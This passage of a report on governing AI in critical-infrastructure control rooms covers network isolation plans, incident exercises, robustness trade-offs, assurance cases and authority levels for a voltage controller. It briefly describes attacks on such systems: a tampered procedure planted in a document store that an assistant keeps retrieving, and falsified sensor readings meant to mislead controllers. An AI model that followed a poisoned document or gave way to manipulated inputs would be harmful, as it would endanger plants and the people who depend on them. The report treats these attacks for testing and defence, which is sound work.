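If an attacker is inside the company's network, freezing one assistant may not be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to cut their vital OT off from every other network for three months while still delivering critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely, in case an attacker planted something before the isolation began. CISA has a programme with the same name. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their internet, telecommunications and vendor connections will be unreliable and that attackers will have some access to OT.

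In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly published instructions for operators, *CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The operator first identifies its vital systems and the customers that depend on them most, such as other utilities and military sites, and sets a target for what it must deliver to those customers, for example in megawatts. It then groups its networks by importance, maps every connection, builds points where staff can disconnect them, and writes and tests an isolation plan.

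The agencies illustrate the plan with a fictional electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five stages. They don't discuss AI, so the right-hand column below applies their stages to the kinds of AI system found in plants.

| Stage | What the company cuts off | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Vendor engineers can't repair a model inside the plant from outside |
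| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Data scientists in the office can't either |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | Models in the cloud or on the business network lose live plant data |
| 4 | Less important links to the OT of other companies | Forecasting models lose some data from neighbouring grids |
| 5 | Everything outside the vital systems | Only models that run entirely inside the boundary continue, without outside updates |

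The company should decide in advance what triggers each stage. An operator that uses AI could also specify in this plan the stage at which it will stop using each model. Otherwise, a forecasting model that loses a data feed at stage 4 might keep producing forecasts from old data without anybody noticing.

A model on a server inside the plant may still depend on something outside. The agencies list shared services that commonly cause trouble, including login systems, storage, backups and the clocks that synchronise computers. An AI product might also need to confirm its licence over the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss its dependence on another. The agencies also want operators to keep a printed copy of the plan, and to check throughout the isolation that no connection has reopened.

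Isolation also creates problems. Systems miss security patches, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff have to carry files in on portable drives that may be infected. A model may also drift during three months without retraining. And isolation doesn't contain an AI failure that is already inside the boundary. If the tampered switching procedure is in the control centre's own document store, the assistant will continue to retrieve it, while the vendor who could help investigate is cut off from the system.

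Few respondents to the 2026 SANS survey were sure they could sustain manual operation for 48 hours, and three months is about 45 times as long. An isolated plant keeps its own control system, though, and the manual work is mainly tasks that used to be done automatically across the boundary, such as exchanging schedules with a neighbouring grid. If an operator has handed such tasks to AI, its staff may no longer remember how to do them.

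iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the agencies' advice draws on a three-year programme in which the Australian Signals Directorate examined many OT environments. The directorate isn't a regulator and can't enforce the three-month target. Neither of its guides describes an operator that has met the target.

### What exercises have tested

CISA ran the first US government exercise for AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. MeriTalk reports that it lasted four hours and had more than 50 participants from agencies and technology companies. A second exercise tested a draft of CISA's playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adding AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It deals mostly with how companies and governments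 can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI.

The exercises had a similar focus. Their stated objectives were to explore information sharing, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, and find weaknesses in response plans. None of the objectives was to measure how quickly participants contained the incident or restored the service.

In a tabletop exercise, participants describe what they would do during an incident. This is an easy way to discover that two managers each expect the other to call the vendor. But a participant who says "we would revoke the assistant's access" hasn't shown that anyone on the night shift knows how, or that the assistant's open sessions would end. Testing this requires staff to carry out the steps on a working copy of the system.

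### What an exercise can measure

An operator could run the tampered-document scenario on a test copy of the assistant, connected to the control-room training simulator. Someone outside the response team alters a document at a recorded time and doesn't tell the staff which one. The exercise can measure containment time from onset because the times of the change and every later answer are known. Four proposed measures would cover most of the response, though operators do not seem to have published results for any of them.

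| Measure | Start or basis | End or result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to quarantine | First unsafe output, with the time of detection recorded separately | Every copy of the bad source is blocked and test requests for it fail |
| Share of evidence recovered | A list of required items, written before the exercise | Percentage that investigators obtain within a set time |
| Rollback success | Every attempt to restore an earlier version | Percentage that pass the acceptance tests within the time allowed |
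| Hours of manual operation | Staff stop using the AI system | Service falls below its target, or the exercise ends |

As in the drill for a faulty base model, the time to quarantine should run until any copies that staff overlooked are also quarantined. The organisers can check for these copies because they know where they put the document and which programs read it.

To score the evidence a team recovers, the organisers might list 12 items, such as the retrieved passages, the model version and the record of who edited the document. A team that recovers nine scores 75%. If the vendor holds all three missing items, more training for the operator's staff won't improve the score, but a better contract might. The organisers should also mark the items needed to identify the cause. A team can recover 11 of the 12 and still fail if the missing one is the passage that contained the false instruction.

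The operator should record hours of manual operation carefully because most exercises end on schedule. If staff run the simulated grid without AI for eight hours and the exercise then stops, the result is "at least eight hours". It doesn't show how they would cope on the third day, when they are tired and routine work has piled up. The operator should test an ordinary shift instead of its most experienced people, and take the service target from its isolation plan. For AI that controls equipment, the operator should also state whether staff had conventional automation or worked entirely by hand.

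A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they seem. If all five rollbacks in a series succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. A utility that held one drill every 15 months, the longest interval the CIP standards allow for testing a response plan, would need five years to complete five. Rollbacks and evidence requests on a test copy don't interrupt the plant, so an operator could practise them every month and run the full exercise, including manual operation, once a year.

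## How the five criteria conflict and how to decide on a deployment

Improving an operator's response times may make something else worse. For example, removing a manager's approval step shortens containment but also removes a check on the AI system. Better design can remove some of these conflicts, but for others somebody has to choose and be accountable for the choice. NIST lists trade-offs between AI techniques among the topics of its planned critical-infrastructure profile, but its concept note contains no rule for settling them.

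### Human approval and speed

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time there can be for approval on a power grid. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, and does not list AI among them.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish staff could absorb more by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, but they had to switch these manually. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57 and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco at 12:33:21, 24 seconds later. Spain had about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity in use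 at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time. In the invented water plant, the four human stages before any action took 720 seconds, 30 times as long as the Spanish collapse.

Faster switching might not have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, maintains that the reactors worked correctly but, as static equipment, could not replace the dynamic control that some power stations were required to provide. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the expert panel recommends analysing automatic activation in detail but does not prescribe its use.

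Approval and speed inherently conflict if a person has to approve each action after the trouble starts, but people can also approve actions in advance. Thapa and colleagues propose a "runtime assurance envelope", which specifies what an AI system may observe, recommend, change or actuate, which limits it must never break, and how uncertain it may be before it has to escalate. Engineers can spend weeks debating the envelope, which software can then enforce in milliseconds. The disadvantage is that the engineers approve a rule without knowing the exact situation in which it will apply.

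Individual approval still suits slower decisions. In Spain, significant voltage variations began at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse, which gave staff time to consider precautions, though not to manage the collapse itself.

### Automatic shutdown and continuity of service

During the blackout, Spanish generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves from high voltage. Some had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and more generators disconnected. Three groups producing a total of about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid, could not stop a failure caused by overvoltage. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI protective systems could amplify a disturbance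 in a similar way if they react to each other.

Better settings would remove part of this conflict. Some generators disconnected without any delay, so a brief spike was enough to lose them. A good fallback removes more of it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose *p* is the probability that an AI system is faulty, *C*<sub>fault</sub> is the cost of leaving a faulty system on, and *C*<sub>needless</sub> is the cost of switching off a healthy one. If switching off prevents the whole loss, the operator should do so when *p* exceeds

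$$p^* = \frac{C_{needless}}{C_{needless}+C_{fault}}$$

With invented costs of €9.9 million for a fault and €100,000 for a needless shutdown, the threshold is 1%. If a conventional controller can take over immediately and a needless switch costs only €1,000 in lost efficiency, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, so the operator can act on much weaker suspicion. Where no safe fallback exists, the conflict is unavoidable, because any threshold will cause some needless outages, miss some faults, or both.

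### Robustness training and accuracy on normal inputs

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to respond correctly anyway. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 image classifiers by comparing them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests.

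The cleanest comparison uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because Bunzel matched all 30 robust models there with non-robust models of the same architecture. On average, the robust models classified 73% of unaltered images correctly, 8.5 percentage points less than their matches, and 47% under attack. A buyer would thus give up accuracy on unaltered images for a model that still misclassifies more than half of attacked ones.

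The size of the loss can vary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a newer training method and reports that it balances normal accuracy and accuracy under attack better than nine earlier methods on another image test. But according to theoretical work that Bunzel also cites, some loss is inherent.

Results from simulated power grids are more encouraging. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained AI agents to control the voltage of a 123-bus local network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the agent set the inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries. The attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of its nominal value. Over 1,200 simulated hours, the strongest attack raised voltage violations from 650 to 5,437 for an agent without adversarial training. An agent trained against that attack had no violations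 under the same attack. It also did slightly better than the ordinary agent without an attack.

This improvement may have come without an apparent loss of performance only because the baseline was weak. Few utilities would install a controller that causes 650 violations in 1,200 hours without any attack, and adversarial training might have reduced the performance of a better ordinary agent. The type of attack used in training also mattered, since an agent trained against a simpler attack still had 257 violations under the stronger one.

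*QSTAformer* (2025) describes a model that judges whether the voltage of a simulated 39-bus grid will remain stable. The model was right in 99.91% of cases on unaltered data and 95.43% under attack. The paper reports that adversarial training reduces accuracy by no more than 5%, but 99.91% leaves almost no room for a loss, so the 5% may instead be the gap between accuracy on unaltered data and accuracy under attack. If adversarial training did lower accuracy by five points, a model that makes one judgement an hour would make 438 more errors a year.

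The conflict therefore seems hard to avoid for image models but may be small for some grid controllers. An operator can ask the vendor to test the same model on the plant's own data, with and without adversarial training. Fixed limits outside the model, such as a minimum chlorine dose, don't reduce its accuracy, but they restrict what it can do.

### Explanation and workload

Even a good explanation takes time to read. If a control-room assistant makes ten recommendations an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the operator spends 20 minutes an hour checking them. In a disturbance that produces 60 an hour, checking them all would take 120 minutes an hour. The operator would have to skip some checks just when the advice matters most, and the maze experiments suggest that people skip the laborious ones first.

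Designers can reduce this load by grouping recommendations that have the same cause. They can also show the violated limit and the fallback first and the rest on request, though no layout helps an operator who has 24 seconds to respond. Reducing false alarms also helps, since CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

### Patching and testing

CISA advises operators to update AI models regularly, but the staged tests it also recommends take time. Whether to wait for them depends on the risk of an attack during testing and the risk that an untested patch causes a failure. In an invented example, attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of using an unpatched flaw to disrupt the plant. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing the same disruption, and ten days of testing would reduce this to 0.5%. Waiting adds about 1 percentage point of risk from attackers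 and removes 1.5 points of risk from the patch, so testing is worthwhile. If attackers begin to exploit the flaw widely and their daily chance rises to 1%, waiting adds almost 10 points. The operator should then patch immediately or isolate the system until the tests are finished.

A test copy that is always ready might shorten the ten days to one. Vendors can also deliver security fixes separately from new versions of the model. The operator can then repair a software library without repeating every test of the model's behaviour, although it still has to check that the repaired library works with the model. These measures reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because any test takes time.

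### Detailed logs and sensitive data

Investigators want complete records of what an AI system received and produced, and CISA recommends keeping them in its example of a maintenance system. But an assistant's log may quote network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents, all of which CISA warns have lasting value to attackers. Thapa and colleagues include logs among the places from which network layouts or passwords could leak.

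Better design removes most of this conflict. The operator can keep the full log inside its own network, on a separate server where the AI system can add entries but can't read or erase them. For each retrieved diagram, the log needs to include only its version and hash, if the operator keeps the old version somewhere safe. The operator can send the vendor extracts when the vendor has to investigate a fault.

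The contract should also forbid the vendor from training on the logs without permission. As CISA points out, a model may retain information from its training data for a long time, so deleting the logs would no longer be enough to remove the information.

### Weighted scores and minimum thresholds

After reducing the conflicts, an operator still has to compare products with different strengths. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for two products that could control dosing in the invented water plant.

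| Criterion | Product A | Product B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Explainability | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| Adversarial robustness | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Incident response | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **80** | **71** | |

Product A has the higher weighted score, but if minimum thresholds apply, it fails on latency and only Product B is acceptable. Changing the weights doesn't easily resolve this conflict, because Product B scores higher only if latency gets more than about 35% of the total weight, with the other four criteria sharing the rest equally.

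The case for thresholds is that strengths on other criteria can't offset some failures. If A's score of 30 means that containment takes 20 minutes and the process safety time is 15 minutes, unsafe water reaches the supply however explainable the product is. Thresholds are also harder to manipulate, because nobody can make a favoured product pass by adjusting the weights.

The case for a score is that thresholds discard information. A product with 59 on one criterion and 95 on the others fails, while one with 61 on everything passes, even though the difference between 59 and 61 may be measurement error. Vendors also have little reason to improve a product that already passes. Finally, strengths sometimes compensate for weaknesses. For example, a controller that is easy to deceive may be acceptable if fixed limits make its worst command harmless.

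The same disagreement appears in research on robustness. *Robust Alignment* ranks training methods by the average of the model's accuracy on normal inputs and its accuracy under attack. By that measure, a model with 80% accuracy on normal inputs and 20% under attack scores the same as one with 50% on both, although few operators would consider them interchangeable. Bunzel reports the two numbers separately because any single score loses information.

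For infrastructure, it makes sense to apply thresholds first and use a score only to choose among the products that pass. The thresholds should depend on the AI system's authority level. Less authority can make up for weaker safeguards, because a system that can only advise needs less protection against its own commands. There should also be a threshold for accuracy in normal operation, which none of the five criteria covers. If no product passes, the operator can lower the authority level or do without AI.

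### Assurance cases

Passing a set of thresholds doesn't explain why the results make a system safe. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that others can attack it. It has four parts, shown here for a hypothetical AI voltage controller:

- **Claim:** The controller can't keep a customer's voltage outside the safe range for more than 60 seconds.
- **Argument:** A separate monitor checks the voltage and switches to a conventional controller when it leaves the range.
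- **Evidence:** In 300 tests with different faults, the monitor restored a safe voltage in time every time.
- **Doubt that would defeat the claim:** The monitor and the AI use the same sensors, so one falsified reading could deceive both.

The 300 tests show with 95% confidence only that the monitor contains at least 99% of faults like those tested, so the team would have to weaken the stated claim to match. The team would also have to install independent sensors or exclude falsified readings from the claim.

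The best-known method for assuring machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage has a template for the argument and a list of the required evidence. At the data stage, developers have to justify that the training data cover the conditions in which the system will run. A voltage controller with training data only from sunny summer days would fail at this stage, before anyone tested the model. AMLAS does not supply numerical limits.

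The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Leveson (2011) argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

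Leveson would rather have analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. An assurance case can include some of this approach by listing doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "defeaters" in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). But a team that wants approval can choose doubts that are easy to refute. The operator should therefore have someone outside the project write them, and the person who signs off should see which remain unresolved.

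### A voltage-control system at three levels of authority

Suppose a local electricity company is considering an AI system like the one Chung and Zhang simulated. Voltage should stay within 5% of its nominal value. The company's engineers calculate that protective equipment will start to disconnect solar installations 60 seconds after voltage leaves this range. The company could give the AI any of the three authority levels. At the lowest, staff would enter the AI's suggested settings in the ordinary control system themselves.

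All the figures in the table are invented, and each level also needs the evidence for the levels below it.

| | Advises only | Acts after approval | Acts alone within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Drill: staff withdraw the system and warn colleagues within 15 minutes of the first bad advice | Tests: conventional software blocks unsafe commands before they reach equipment | 300 fault tests, all contained within 60 seconds of onset |
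| Explainability | Trial: operators can find the predicted voltages, the age of the data and any violated limit | Simulator trial at realistic speed: operators reject 95% of planted bad commands | Engineers can reconstruct any action from the log |
| Adversarial robustness | Independent readings expose bad advice when testers falsify the AI's inputs | Software still blocks unsafe commands when testers falsify several readings at once | The worst commands the limits allow cause no hazard or loss of service |
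| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Verified signature, fixed version, complete AIBOM | Successful rollback on a test copy | The system runs on site without the vendor |
| Incident response | Staff complete a normal shift without the AI | Drill: staff revoke its permissions and cancel queued commands | Full exercise with the conventional controller, then by hand |
| Who signs | Control-room manager and head of OT security | Also the head of grid operations | Also a senior executive, after an independent safety review |
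| Trigger for less authority | Two unexplained unsafe recommendations in a month: switch off | An operator approves a planted bad command, or the vendor makes an untested change: advice only | The AI causes a voltage violation, a fallback test fails, or the grid layout changes: conventional control |

The simulator trial matters most at the middle level because the operator's judgement is one of the main safeguards there. At the highest level, the limits and the fallback replace that judgement.

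Chung and Zhang found no voltage violations, which would count as evidence of robustness at any level, but they tested only one simulated network and changes of up to 10% in the voltage readings. Their agent also switched equipment about 40% more often under one type of attack than under another. An attacker could exploit this to wear out the equipment without causing a voltage violation, so the fixed limits should include a maximum number of switching operations per day.

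The people who sign off on a deployment should have the power to refuse it. CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The vendor can vouch for its own test results but not for the company's grid. Any operator on shift should be able to reduce the AI's authority immediately, but raising it again should require all the signatures.

If the AI loses its highest authority level during a disturbance, the company should switch to the conventional controller rather than have operators approve the AI's commands. Otherwise, operators would suddenly have to approve dozens of commands during an emergency, much as Waymo's staff faced a surge of requests during the San Francisco power cut. The company can decide later whether the AI should return at the middle level.

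A trial period at a lower level provides useful evidence, but little of it is about rare events. If serious voltage disturbances occur independently and on average once every five years, a one-year trial has an 82% chance of containing none. The company would therefore also need simulated disturbances, even if the trial went well.

### The option of using no AI

CISA advises operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. Spain had such an option for voltage control. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) reports that most Spanish renewable generators kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. For many years, the rules had required these generators to be capable of controlling voltage, but the grid operator planned to start using this capability only in late 2025. Conventional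 software can also calculate the gap between the reactive power the grid needs and what generators supply, but pv magazine reports that operators lacked real-time monitoring of it.

The fair comparison is therefore with the best conventional system the company could install, rather than with its current system. If, to use invented figures again, AI would save €200,000 a year compared with today's manual switching and conventional automation would save €170,000, AI would add only €30,000 a year. That would have to cover the extra tests, exercises and reviews in the table. Chung and Zhang compared their agent only with other AI agents, so they didn't test whether AI would outperform a conventional controller.

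Operators who decide against AI may still need to replace manual switching, which was too slow in Spain. A conventional automatic controller also needs tested limits, a fallback and trained staff, but engineers already have established methods for showing that it works.
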